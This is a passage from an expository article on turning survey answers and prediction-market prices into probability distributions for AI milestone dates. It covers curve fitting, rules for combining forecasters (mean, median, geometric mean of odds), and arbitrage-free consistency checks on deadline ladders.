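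Adamczewski's "flexible distributions" interpolate between the answers with a smooth curve, and can have an earliest or latest possible date. An example in MakeDistribution's *make distribution*, the program that connects users to his paid service, takes three pairs as input (10% at 0, 50% at 1 and 90% at 4) and returns a curve from which the user can read any probability or quantile. The algorithm is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves for the survey, so other people can inspect the results.

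The software package *distfromq* does a similar job with a documented method. Between the quotes it uses a *monotone cubic spline*, a chain of cubic polynomials that meet at the quotes with matching slopes and never fall. Beyond the outermost quotes it switches to a family that the user picks. To set the upper tail, it takes the last two quotes, at x₁ and x₂, and finds the points z₁ and z₂ where the family's standard form reaches the same two probabilities. The tail is then a stretched and shifted copy of that standard form, with

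stretch b = (x₂ − x₁)/(z₂ − z₁), shift a = x₂ − b z₂

The lognormal version does the same with the logarithms of the dates. For the invented forecaster, the upper tail depends only on the 45% at year 5 and 65% at year 10. A normal tail puts the 90th percentile at 19 years, a Cauchy tail (a bell shape with much heavier ends) at 29, and a lognormal tail at 34. All three curves pass through the same quotes and use the same spline between them.

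The lower tail can also put probability on dates before the forecast. The package uses normal tails by default, and a normal curve has no earliest date. With the invented quotes, it puts about 9% of the probability before 1 January 2027, the day of the forecast. Lognormal tails avoid this because they start at zero. Whichever tail the user picks, the method spreads all of the last 35% over finite dates. The analyst therefore has to set aside any probability that the event never happens first, by fitting the curve to the conditional probabilities from the previous section and then scaling it down.

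A curve that passes exactly through every answer also reproduces the careless ones. Someone who types 20%, 21% and 65% may have given the middle question little thought, but an exact curve will still show almost no chance of arrival for three years, followed by a surge. A two-parameter family would smooth this out. If the answers fall from one year to a later one, no valid curve can pass through them all, because cumulative probability can't decrease. Exact curves make most sense when the forecaster can see the result and object to it.

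Decision analysts have built families of distributions for the same purpose. *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* presents one that matches any symmetric set of three quantiles, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% years, once the analyst has set the limits of the range. It suits fixed-probability surveys but not the invented quotes of 20%, 45% and 65%, which are not symmetric. If the range has a limit at only one end, as it usually does for waiting times, this family always has a lognormal tail. *The Generalized Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distribution System* adds a separate parameter for the weight of the tail, which the analyst must choose.

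### How much the choice mattered in the 2023 survey

The flexible curves barely changed the survey's combined forecast. Adamczewski also tried the Weibull and the generalised gamma, each with squared error and with log loss, and none of them had a large effect. This is probably because most of the gamma fits were already acceptable, though he says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small, since some of the errors are biased in one direction. The way he combined the individual curves had a larger effect.

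The choice of distribution family therefore matters less for the survey's combined curve than for individual curves, especially those based on answers that cover only one end of the distribution. For example, a respondent might give the median answers to the fixed-year question about occupations: 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A Weibull through the last two answers reaches 50% after about 142 years, and a lognormal after about 229. Joining the same two answers with a constant hazard and extending it gives about 257. All three medians are extrapolations to at least 90 years after the last date in the question. The 0% answer does little to help choose between the Weibull and the lognormal, because both put less than 1% on the first 10 years.

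### Which families fit observed waiting times?

Records of past events can partly test the distribution families. Polymarket, a large betting site, lists many contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline. *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026) assumes a constant hazard within each category of event. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) checks that assumption against the time between a market's opening and the event, for military and geopolitical actions, company disclosures and regulatory decisions.

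The comparison uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a family fits and adds two points for every parameter, so a lower score is better. Nechepurenko treats a score four points lower as enough to prefer the more complex family.

| Sample | Exponential | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three categories, November 2024 to April 2026 (57 markets) | 476.59 | 454.66 | 454.70 |
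| All three categories, October 2020 to October 2024 (33 markets) | 233.99 | 230.66 | 230.85 |
| Formal regulatory decisions only, November 2024 to April 2026 (22 markets) | 179.45 | 180.50 | 182.55 |

In the largest sample, the exponential fits worse by 22 points, and a separate test of fit also rejects it. The Weibull and the lognormal fit almost equally well, but they put the invented forecaster's 90th percentile at 23 and 32 years, respectively, so the data do little to settle the tail.

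For formal regulatory decisions, such as confirmations and antitrust reviews, the exponential ranks slightly ahead. Nechepurenko concludes that the pooled result partly reflects a mixture of events with different hazards, each of which may be roughly constant. The ranking overstates the evidence for constant hazards, though. The exponential is a Weibull with k = 1, so a Weibull can always fit at least as well, and here it ranks lower only because of the two-point penalty for its extra parameter. Data from 22 markets are not enough to distinguish a constant hazard from one that changes slowly.

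These results transfer poorly to AI dates. The sample leaves out every market where the deadline passed without the event, so it contains no very long waits and no cases where the event never happened. The waits are also short, with half of the events in the larger sample coming within about 16 days under the exponential fit. The dates themselves are uncertain, because a language model recovered them from news reports, and a second pass over 50 markets agreed on the exact day only 58% of the time.

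The point about mixtures is more useful because it follows from arithmetic and holds on any timescale. Suppose half of a group of events have a yearly hazard of 50% and the other half 5%. The average hazard is 27.5% in the first year. By the fourth year it is about 11%, because most of the fast events have happened and the remaining ones are mostly slow, although no single event's hazard has changed. The same effect applies to a single event when a forecaster is unsure whether AI is on a fast path or a slow one. Each year without the milestone makes the slow path more likely and lowers the forecaster's hazard for the next year. Extending the last hazard unchanged will therefore make the tail too short, unless the forecaster also expects progress to speed up.

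## How are many forecasters combined?

A survey that fits a curve to each respondent's answers produces hundreds of curves, but most readers want one. The curves are usually averaged with equal weight on each forecaster, either by probability or by year. *Averaging probabilities* means choosing a date and averaging the forecasters' probabilities of arrival by then. *Averaging years* means choosing a probability, such as 50%, and averaging the years in which the curves reach it. Repeating either step across the full range of dates or probabilities produces a combined curve.

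Averaging forecasters' probabilities can give a very different result from averaging their years. Suppose one forecaster spreads all the probability evenly over the 2030s and another spreads it evenly over the 2070s. The mean of their cumulative probabilities rises to 50% by 2040, stays flat until 2070, and reaches 100% by 2080. The mean of their years at each probability level puts all the probability in the 2050s, a decade that both forecasters ruled out.

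### Why the mean year fails

A few enormous answers can dominate the mean, because a wait cannot be shorter than zero but has no upper limit. In the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median answer for the number of years until a 90% chance that every occupation could be automated was 100, but the mean was about a million. One answer of a million years among a thousand replies adds a thousand years to the mean. Some people who gave enormous answers may have meant "never", so deleting their answers would bias the result towards early dates.

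A *geometric mean* of the waits is less sensitive. The analyst multiplies n waits together and takes the nth root, which amounts to averaging their logarithms. This makes sense if forecasters are as likely to guess twice the true wait as half of it. But for waits of 10, 20 and 1,000,000 years it still gives 585 years, and a single wait of zero would make the result zero. Adamczewski found the median the only workable way of combining years. For these three waits it is 20 years, and it can also handle "never", which counts as later than every date.

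The median also gives the same curve whether it is taken over probabilities at each date or over dates at each probability. Adamczewski suspected this was a theorem but had not found a proof. The proof is short for an odd number of forecasters. The median probability by date d is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the forecasters give at least 50% by d. These are the forecasters whose 50% year is d or earlier, so the median 50% year is also d or earlier. The same argument works for any probability.

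With an even number of forecasters, the median is usually the average of the middle two answers, so the property can fail. It fails for the pair who chose the 2030s and the 2070s, because the median of two numbers is their mean. In a survey with hundreds of respondents, the middle two answers are normally so close that this makes no practical difference.

### Three ways to average probabilities

The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p). Suppose three forecasters give 1%, 40% and 90% for arrival by the same date.

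| Rule | Calculation | Result | Result if the 1% were 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the probabilities and divide by their number | 43.7% | 43.4% |
| Median | Take the middle probability | 40% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the odds, take the nth root, and convert the result back to a probability | 28.2% | 15.4% |

The three odds are 1/99, 2/3 and 9. Their product is 0.0606, so their geometric mean is the cube root of that, 0.393. This converts to a probability of 0.393/1.393, or 28.2%.

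The last column shows how the rules differ on extreme answers. When one forecaster moves from 1% to 0.1%, a tenfold drop, the arithmetic mean falls by only 0.3 percentage points. The median doesn't change, since that answer is still below the middle one. The geometric mean of odds nearly halves. Adamczewski finds this sensitivity appealing in theory, but only if extreme answers should be taken at face value, and the evidence on overconfidence suggests that many should not.

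The arithmetic mean suits a reader who thinks one forecaster is right but has no idea which. The resulting curve is a *mixture model*, a weighted sum of simpler distributions, here one per forecaster. Its hazard can fall over time even if no single forecaster's does, for the reason given at the end of the previous section.

We can see the effect on a whole curve by adding two more invented forecasters, one who expects fast progress and one who expects slow progress.

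| | By year 2 | By year 5 | By year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented forecaster | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| Fast colleague | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Slow colleague | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 45% | 57% |
| Median | 20% | 45% | 65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13% | 37% | 61% |

The median matches the invented forecaster's quotes here because that forecaster is in the middle each time. It is below the mean at year 2, where the fast colleague raises the mean, and above it at year 10, where the slow colleague lowers the mean.

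Subtracting two points on a combined curve reliably gives the probability for the years between them only if the curve is an arithmetic mean. The three forecasters put 20%, 10% and 6% on years 5 to 10. Their average is 12%, and the mean curve rises by 12 points over that period. The median of their probabilities is 10%, but the median curve rises by 20 points. The geometric mean of odds rises by almost 25 points, which is more than any of the three forecasters puts on those years. Averaging the forecasters' probabilities for a particular period directly, or using the arithmetic mean of their curves, avoids this problem.

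### What if forecasters have the same information?

If three forecasters all answer 80%, every rule in the table gives 80%. Whether that is correct depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose each began at even odds and then saw evidence that multiplied the odds by four. If all three saw the same evidence, the group knows no more than any one member, and 80% is correct. If each saw independent evidence, someone who knew all of it would multiply the odds by four three times, giving odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

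None of the three rules can produce 98.5% from these answers, because each gives a result between the lowest and the highest forecast. An analyst who believes the forecasters have separate evidence can move the result further from 50% by raising the combined odds to a power greater than one. In this example, a power of three would be right for fully independent evidence and a power of one for fully shared evidence. The analyst can't tell from the answers alone which case applies.

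For AI dates, much of the evidence is probably shared, since forecasters read the same benchmark results and company announcements. For example, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts of when a company would rather depend on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They relied on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The earliest of their previous forecasts had put the 50% point just before 2029, but every member of the group now expected the milestone in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Treating their agreement as several independent pieces of evidence would count METR's estimate several times.

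With the arithmetic mean, the answer also depends on whether the group combines its forecasts before or after updating on news that everyone sees. Suppose a new result doubles the odds for each of the forecasters at 1%, 40% and 90%. Their probabilities become 2%, 57% and 95%, with a mean of 51%. Doubling the odds of the original mean, 43.7%, gives 61%. The geometric mean of odds gives 44% in either order, and the median gives 57%. Getting the same answer in either order is an advantage when forecasters agree about what the news means, but they often don't.

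### Zeros and ones

The geometric mean multiplies odds, so a single forecast of 0% makes the combined probability 0%, whatever the other forecasters think, and a single forecast of 100% makes it 100%. If a group includes both, the geometric mean of odds is undefined because the calculation would multiply zero by infinity.

A small group can avoid the problem if nobody gives an extreme answer. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, published its members' forecasts for an AI system that could pass a Turing test against judges who actively try to expose it. During an update of a review of AI timelines by the research organisation Epoch AI, an analyst fitted a gamma curve to each member's answers and combined the curves with the geometric mean of odds. The combined probability was 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, reaching 50% in 2043. Samotsvety had combined the forecasts slightly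 differently, and its probabilities were slightly lower in the short term, slightly higher in the medium term and lower in the long term.

Another analyst fitted one straight line to Samotsvety's estimates instead of using individual curves, plotting probability against the logarithm of the years since 2022. The line reached 50% in 2042, almost the same year as in the Epoch calculation, but it reached 90% in 2148, compared with 2104 in Epoch's. As with individual curves, the choice of method mattered mainly in the tail.

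Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds on the AI Impacts survey. At almost any date, many of the fitted curves were so close to 0% or 100% that they were rounded to exactly those values. Standard computer arithmetic can store a probability of one in a billion billion, but it rounds one minus that number to exactly 1. Extremely high probabilities therefore become certainties before equally extreme low ones do, which biases the combined curve upwards. Better arithmetic would fix the rounding, but not the answers of exactly 0% or 100% that many respondents gave.

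One way around this is to *winsorize* the answers, which means replacing anything beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. The result then depends heavily on the limit. If the three forecasts are 0%, 40% and 90%, replacing the 0% with 1% gives a combined probability of 28%, while 0.1% gives 15% and 0.01% gives 8%. Adamczewski considered winsorizing too subjective for a headline figure.

He did use winsorizing to show how much the arithmetic mean discounts extreme answers. On both the task and occupation questions, the mean roughly matched a geometric mean of odds with every forecast below 10% raised to 10% and every forecast above 90% lowered to 90%. He regards that as a severe limit, especially since half of the respondents had to name the years when the probability would reach 10% and 90%. It would be strange to ask for a 90% year and then treat 90% as the highest probability anyone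 can be trusted to give.

### How much the rule changed the 2023 results

The published analysis of the 2023 round fitted gamma curves and took the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, separately for tasks and occupations. Adamczewski used curves that pass through every answer, combined the two questions, and took the median.

| Combined curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
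| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These are Adamczewski's figures. For occupations, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a slightly later 50% year, 2116.

The bottom row differs from the others in three ways, but its 50% year moved to 2073 mainly because it pools the two questions. The change of curve family had little effect. Adamczewski notes that his method gave nearly the same 50% years as the published method when he kept the questions separate. Pooling them produced a date between those two years.

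Adamczewski's combined curve reached 80% in 2103, before either published curve, because it used the median instead of the mean. Pooling the questions can't explain this, since a pooled mean would have run between the two published curves and reached 80% between 2110 and 2843. The median removed the influence of a minority who gave low probabilities even for distant dates. That minority is also why the mean for occupations takes more than 800 years to reach 80%.

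At the early end, the median has the opposite effect, because it removes the influence of a minority who expect the milestone soon. The resulting curve is much steeper, rising from 20% to 80% in 55 years, compared with 79 years for the published curve for tasks. Adamczewski saw the same pattern in all six milestones he plotted, including the automation of truck driving and surgery. Both analyses use the same answers, so the steeper curve is not evidence that researchers are more certain than the earlier analysis suggested.

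Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result for years and probabilities. He is moderately confident about pooling the task and occupation questions, because he thinks they are so similar that they should get the same answer, and that separate results let readers pick whichever they prefer. He looked at 20 articles that cite the survey, and seven gave at least one of the two results. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both.

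The argument against pooling the answers is that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation question came after a series of questions about particular jobs. Adamczewski replies that the original analysis already combined people who gave years with people who gave probabilities, even though the two framings produced very different answers. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't make the pooled date of 2073 a better estimate. That date depends on weighting the two questions equally, which Adamczewski did by resampling the occupation answers because fewer people had seen that question. Giving the task question more weight would have made the date earlier.

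The round that AI Impacts published in September 2026 again kept the questions separate. Portfolio does not say whether the 50% years of 2042 and 2098 come from a mean or a median. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts planned to use his code for later rounds, but the code can calculate both. If the 2023 data are a guide, the choice between mean and median has little effect on either 50% year, so it probably doesn't explain the fall from 2047 to 2042 for tasks. Comparing the 20% or 80% years between the two rounds would be unsafe without knowing which was used.

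### When opinion has two clusters

A combined probability of 50% could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the group is nearly certain the milestone will arrive by a given date and the other half is nearly certain it won't. Answers to the occupation question in 2023 were close to the second case. When Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities for 2080 and 2100, he found one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Answers about tasks were also skewed, but did not split this sharply at any date.

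Neither the mean nor the median describes a group well when its forecasts are split between low and high values. Suppose 51 people give 5% and 49 people give 95%. The mean is 49%, although nobody gave a forecast near that. The median is 5%, but if two people switch from 5% to 95%, it jumps to 95%, while the mean rises by only about two points. A large change in a published median can therefore result from a few respondents changing their forecasts, or from a slightly different sample.

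Earlier plots of the survey showed a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves, along with a 95% *bootstrap interval* around the mean. To calculate this interval, the analyst repeatedly draws new samples from the existing answers and records how much the mean changes. The interval measures how precise the estimate of the mean is, but gives very little information about how much respondents disagree. If half of 1,000 experts answered 0% and the other half answered 100%, the interval would run from about 47% to 53%, and a casual reader might think the experts nearly agreed.

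Adamczewski instead shades the area that contains the middle half of the individual curves at each date. The shaded area runs from 1% to 60% in 2048, when his combined curve is at 20%, and from 25% to 100% in 2103, when the combined curve is at 80%. An area wide enough for 95% of the curves would fill nearly the whole plot. Some of this spread arises because respondents saw differently worded questions, so it overstates how much they would disagree if they had all answered the same one.

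Even the shaded area can hide two clusters, because a range from 5% to 95% looks the same whether opinions are spread evenly across it or bunched at the two ends. A histogram of the individual probabilities at one or two important dates would show the difference, and the survey already has the data for it.

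## Which market prices fit together as one distribution?

Market prices need no averaging rule, because trading already combines the traders' opinions into one price per contract. But the contracts in a deadline ladder trade separately, so the prices for 2032 and 2037 may be inconsistent. Before treating a ladder as a forecast, an analyst has to check that a single distribution over event dates could produce all of its prices.

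Each contract has two sides. A Yes share pays one dollar if the milestone arrives by the deadline, and a No share pays one dollar if it doesn't. Leaving interest and risk aside, the prices correspond to some distribution if they meet three conditions:

- Every price lies between 0 and 1.
- The Yes and No prices for the same deadline add up to 1.
- A Yes share with a later deadline never costs less than one with an earlier deadline.

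Prices that break any of these conditions allow *arbitrage*, a combination of trades with a guaranteed profit. If Yes and No for one deadline cost $0.97 together, a trader can buy both and collect a dollar whatever happens. If they cost $1.03 together, the trader can sell both.

The rule about deadlines also follows from a trade. If the invented 5-year price stays at 0.45 but the 10-year contract costs 0.40 instead of 0.65, a trader can buy 10-year Yes for 0.40 and 5-year No for 0.55, for a total of 0.95.

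| Arrival of the milestone | 10-year Yes pays | 5-year No pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Between years 5 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Later or never | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The trader makes at least five cents in every case, and $1.05 if the milestone arrives between years 5 and 10.

Prices that meet all three conditions allow no such trade. Subtracting neighbouring prices gives probabilities that are never negative, and whatever remains after the last deadline goes to "later or never". Under that distribution, every share and every combination of shares costs exactly its average payoff. No combination can therefore always pay more than it costs, because its average payoff would then exceed its cost.

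### Bid and ask prices

A real contract has both a *bid*, the highest price anyone is offering to pay, and an *ask*, the lowest price anyone will accept. The trader in the example buys 10-year Yes at its ask. Buying 5-year No amounts to selling 5-year Yes, so it costs one minus the 5-year bid. The trade makes a guaranteed profit only if the 10-year ask is below the 5-year bid.

Suppose the market shows these quotes:

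| Contract | Bid | Ask | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 5-year | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 10-year | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The midpoints are out of order, but the trade costs 0.44 + 0.57 = 1.01 and would lose a cent in two of the three outcomes. *Detecting and repairing arbitrage in traded option prices* (Cohen, Reisinger and Wang, 2020) calls an arbitrage executable only if a trader can carry it out at the quoted bids and asks. By that standard, a ladder is consistent if no bid exceeds the ask for a later deadline. An analyst can then fit all the quotes with one distribution by setting the cumulative probability at each deadline to the highest bid at that deadline or any earlier one. Here, those probabilities are 0.19, 0.43 and 0.43.

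### Repairing prices that are out of order

Many data sets record one price per contract, such as the midpoint or the last trade. If a contract for a later date has a lower price than one for an earlier date, no valid curve can pass through both prices. *Isotonic regression* replaces the prices with the set that never falls from one date to the next and has the smallest sum of squared changes from the originals. Whenever a price is below the one before it, both are replaced by their average, so 0.45 and 0.40 both become 0.425. If that average is below the price before it, that price is included and all three are averaged. For example, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.20 first become 0.40, 0.35 and 0.35, and then all three become 0.367.

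With both prices repaired to 0.425, the distribution gives the milestone no chance of arriving between years 5 and 10, which presumably no trader believes. The repaired ladder is a valid distribution, but its flat stretch reflects a conflict in the data and shouldn't count as a forecast about those years.

Averaging also treats both prices as equally reliable. The average of 0.425 is below the 5-year bid of 0.43 in the table of quotes, although a common price of 0.43 or 0.44 would have fitted both contracts. Cohen, Reisinger and Wang avoid this by setting a smaller penalty for moving a price with a wide gap between bid and ask, and a large penalty for moving any price outside that gap. For these quotes, their rule raises the 10-year price to its ask of 0.44 and lowers the 5-year price by one cent to match.

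Cohen and colleagues also minimise absolute changes instead of squared ones, which tends to change a few prices and leave the rest alone rather than spread small changes over many. That makes sense if most violations come from a few contracts that nobody has traded recently. They tested the method on currency options from 2007 to 2018, and on a typical day it had to change almost none of the prices. For nearly all the major currencies, most violations were between different expiry dates. A long run of mild violations came from overpriced one-day options, and they suspect the overpricing came from how Bloomberg, the data provider, cleaned its data. An apparent arbitrage in downloaded prices may therefore never have existed in the market.

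### Reading a whole ladder

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts, gives the most detailed method for ladders. One ladder had 63 deadlines during 2026 for a United States strike on Iran. On 21 February, a week before the strike, a Yes share cost 0.20 for a strike by 28 February, 0.63 for one by 31 March and 0.75 for one by 31 December.

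Fan, Sun and Zhao take one reading a day, at midnight. They first remove *wash trades*, which move shares back and forth between accounts without changing anyone's position. They then keep the contracts that are still open and have traded in the previous three days, and use isotonic regression to put the prices in order. The result is F_t at each deadline, which they split into two factors:

F_t(d) = π_t × G_t(d)

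Here π_t is the price for the latest deadline, which is the probability that the event happens by then. G_t(d) is the probability that it happens by date d, given that it happens by the latest deadline. For Iran, π_t was 75%. If a strike came in 2026, the chance that it would come by 28 February was 0.20/0.75, or 27%, and the chance that it would come by 31 March was 84%. Conditional survey questions separate whether an event happens from when it happens in the same way.

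Between deadlines the method assumes a constant hazard. To find the probability of a strike by 7 March, which is 7 days into the 31-day gap between the first two deadlines, start from the survival probabilities of 80% and 37%:

S_t(7 March) = 0.80 × (0.37/0.80)^(7/31) = 0.67

The ladder therefore gave a 33% chance of a strike by 7 March, a date for which these three contracts had no price. The implied hazards were 3.1% a day until the end of February, 2.5% a day in March, and 0.14% a day for the rest of the year. These prices suggested that a strike that had not happened by the end of March would probably not happen soon. The strike happened on 28 February, just before the deadline of the contract that had cost 0.20.

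The split depends on which deadlines the platform lists. Without the December contract, π_t would have been 63%, and the chance of a strike by 28 February, given a strike within the ladder, would have been 32% instead of 27%. An analyst tracking π_t should therefore check that a change doesn't come from a new contract.

The same steps work on the OpenAI ladder from the first section, with prices of 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. These prices already rise with the deadline. π_t is 44%, and if the announcement comes before 2030, the chance that it comes before 2027 is 34% and before 2028 is 59%. Assuming a constant hazard between the 2028 and 2030 deadlines, the unconditional chance that it comes before 2029 is 36%.

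For the invented quotes, π_t is 65%, and G_t is 31% at year 2 and 69% at year 5. The median is 6.05 years, the same as for the constant-hazard curve in the third section, because the two methods are identical up to the last quote. They differ after year 10, the latest deadline, where Fan, Sun and Zhao stop. The remaining 35% is not assigned to any date, so the forecast has no 90th percentile.

Ladder prices are rarely far out of order. Fan and colleagues found a later deadline priced more than 0.02 below an earlier one in only 0.6% of 12,573 daily readings from 282 ladders. Some of those cases may not have been real misorderings, since the last trades in two contracts can be days apart. However, all the ladders were about geopolitics, where most trading concerns the next few weeks or months. Ladders on AI milestones have deadlines years away, so their prices could be less orderly.

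### Negative probabilities

Subtracting prices without checking their order can produce a negative probability. In the example with prices of 0.45 and 0.40, the probability of arrival between years 5 and 10 would be −5%. This error is easy to see in the ladder but harder to spot in option markets, because recovering probabilities there takes two rounds of subtraction.

A call option on a company's stock pays the amount by which the stock price exceeds a fixed *strike price* on a given day, or nothing if it doesn't. Suppose that calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 dollars cost 12, 8 and 3 dollars. These prices fall as the strike rises, as they should. A trader buys the calls at 90 and 110 and sells two at 100. This position pays ten dollars if the stock ends at exactly 100, less on either side, and nothing below 90 or above 110. It costs 12 − 16 + 3 = −1 dollars, so the trader receives a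 dollar for taking a position that can't lose money at expiry. If the stock could only end at multiples of ten dollars, the cost should be ten dollars times the probability of ending at 100, so that probability would have to be −10%.

Guterding (2023), in *Sparse modeling approach to the arbitrage-free interpolation of plain-vanilla option prices*, deliberately created a larger case. He added three bell curves with weights of 0.55, −0.20 and 0.65. The weights sum to 1, but the resulting "density" is negative in places. He calculated option prices from it and converted them to implied volatilities, the form in which traders usually compare options. The arbitrage was not directly visible in the implied volatilities.

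His remedy is to search only among nonnegative densities that integrate to 1 and choose one whose option prices come closest to the inputs. He adds a penalty to smooth the result. No valid density can match inconsistent prices exactly. For a ladder, the same search over the masses, with squared error and no penalty, reduces to isotonic regression.

### Milestones that imply each other

Consistency also matters between ladders. If milestone A cannot happen without milestone B, then A cannot be likelier than B by any date:

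F_A(d) ≤ F_B(d) for every d

If OpenAI announces AGI, then some company has announced it, so a contract on any company should cost at least as much as a contract on OpenAI with the same deadline and the same definition of AGI. For example, if the OpenAI contract for 2030 cost 0.44 and the contract on any company cost 0.40, a trader could buy No on OpenAI and Yes on any company for a total of 0.96 and be sure of receiving at least a dollar.

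The AI Impacts survey seems to break this rule, since its 50% year for automating every occupation is 56 years later than its 50% year for every task. Nobody can trade on survey answers, so no arbitrage closes the gap.

The rule applies only if the implication holds under the exact wording of both questions, which is hard to check at scale. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to look for logical links among 46,360 pairs of Polymarket markets on the 2024 US elections. The model marked 1,576 pairs as dependent. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and a manual check left 13 that met the paper's strict definition, under which a set of outcomes in one market comes true exactly when a set in the other does. Most of the rejected pairs either had a looser connection, such as the winner of a swing state and the winner of the presidency,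 or involved different elections that the model had treated as the same. Markets on AGI would probably produce many false matches too, because the term has so many definitions.

### Are the Metaculus questions inconsistent?

Some readers have argued that Metaculus's forecasts about AI contradict each other. At one time the median date was 14 April 2026 for weakly general AI (weak AGI) and 26 January 2031 for general AI, about 57 months later. But on a separate question, the median forecast for the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was only about 26 months.

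Subtracting the medians is the wrong test. Suppose a forecaster thinks that three scenarios are equally likely:

| Scenario | Weak AI arrives | General AI arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 1 | Year 7 | 6 years |
| B | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| C | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 years |
| Median | Year 2 | Year 7 | 2 years |

The medians are five years apart, but the median gap is two years. The forecaster has made no mistake, because the two medians come from different scenarios, B for weak AI and A for general AI. The difference between the means always equals the mean gap. Here the means are 4⅓ and 7⅔ years, so the mean gap is 3⅓ years.

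Two median dates on their own are compatible with any positive median gap. Half the probability can go to scenarios where weak AI comes early and general AI takes a long time, and half to scenarios where weak AI comes later and general AI follows quickly. So the figures of 57 and 26 months prove neither inconsistency nor consistency. Different people may have answered each question, some forecasts may have been old, and the question about the gap may have used another definition of weak AGI.

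Comparing the two dates at the same probability is a better test. In October 2026, the lower quartile was September 2026 for the weakly general system and March 2028 for the general one, and the medians were September 2027 and November 2030. The general system comes later at both probabilities, as it should if any system that passes the general tests would also count as weakly general. The probability on past dates, described in the first section, is a clearer fault.

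### How much arbitrage is there?

Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so researchers can estimate how much people earn from inconsistent prices. Two estimates for the twelve months from April 2024 differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

Saguillo and colleagues found apparent arbitrage between the Yes and No sides of 7,051 out of about 17,200 contracts. They also found it in 662 of 1,578 markets with several mutually exclusive outcomes, where the Yes prices should add up to 1. They estimate that traders made about $39.6 million from arbitrage. Roughly $29 million came from sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, $10.6 million from buying or selling both sides of one contract, and less than $100,000 from pairs of related markets.

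These figures probably overstate how often a guaranteed profit was available. The researchers worked with average prices from completed trades and carried the last price forward for up to two and a half hours, so two prices in a comparison may never have been available at the same time. To measure profits, they grouped each trader's purchases over about an hour. Someone who bought Yes at 0.55 and then No at 0.40 half an hour later would show a profit of five cents, but would have risked the price moving the other way in between.

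Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used much stricter criteria. They counted a profit only if the trader assembled a complete set of outcomes within ten minutes, or acquired shares and about ten seconds later used a Polymarket tool to convert them into another set with the same payoff. Profits counted this way total $291,424 for the same twelve months and about $1.12 million for their whole sample. They left out arbitrage between Yes and No on one contract. In a week of data from May 2026, the Yes and No order books mirrored each other except for 20 isolated mismatches, which they attributed to the data feed.

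The conversion tool matters because it lets traders collect their profit at once. In a market with three outcomes, No shares on two of them pay the same as a dollar plus a Yes share on the third. Polymarket lets traders convert the No shares into the dollar and the Yes share, but not the reverse. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes of mispricing that traders could have exploited with the tool, and 2,098 in the opposite direction, where no conversion is available. Traders could still profit from some of those, but only by buying a complete set and waiting for the event to resolve.

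The long wait for payment is a serious drawback of AI contracts. In the example at the start of this section, the trader pays 0.95 and may not get the dollar until the 5-year deadline, which is a guaranteed return of about 1% a year. The profit can also be small. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026), a study of basketball contracts, concludes that the small number of shares available at each price limits risk-free profit. If only 200 shares are for sale at the wrong price, a five-cent error is worth ten dollars. A long-dated ladder could therefore stay slightly out of order for months without anyone bothering to correct it.

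### Markets that keep their own prices consistent

Instead of relying on traders to correct the prices, a platform can calculate them all from one formula. Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, study markets in *interval securities*, which pay a dollar if the outcome falls within a chosen range. An automated market maker, a program that is always ready to buy or sell, sets the prices. One common formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule:

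price of interval i = e^(θᵢ/b) / Σⱼ e^(θⱼ/b)

Here θᵢ is the number of shares the program has sold on interval i, and b controls how slowly prices move. The prices are all positive and sum to 1, so they form a valid distribution after every trade.

In the invented four-period example with b = 100, a trader who thinks years 2 to 5 are underpriced buys 40 shares of that interval for $11.60.

| Interval | Price before | Price after |
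|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 2 | 0.20 | 0.178 |
| Years 2 to 5 | 0.25 | 0.332 |
| Years 5 to 10 | 0.20 | 0.178 |
| Later or never | 0.35 | 0.312 |

The probability of arrival by year 5 rises from 45% to 51%, and the probability by year 10 also rises, from 65% to 69%. With a separate contract for each date, buying 5-year Yes would move only the 5-year price, and a large enough order could push it above the 10-year price.

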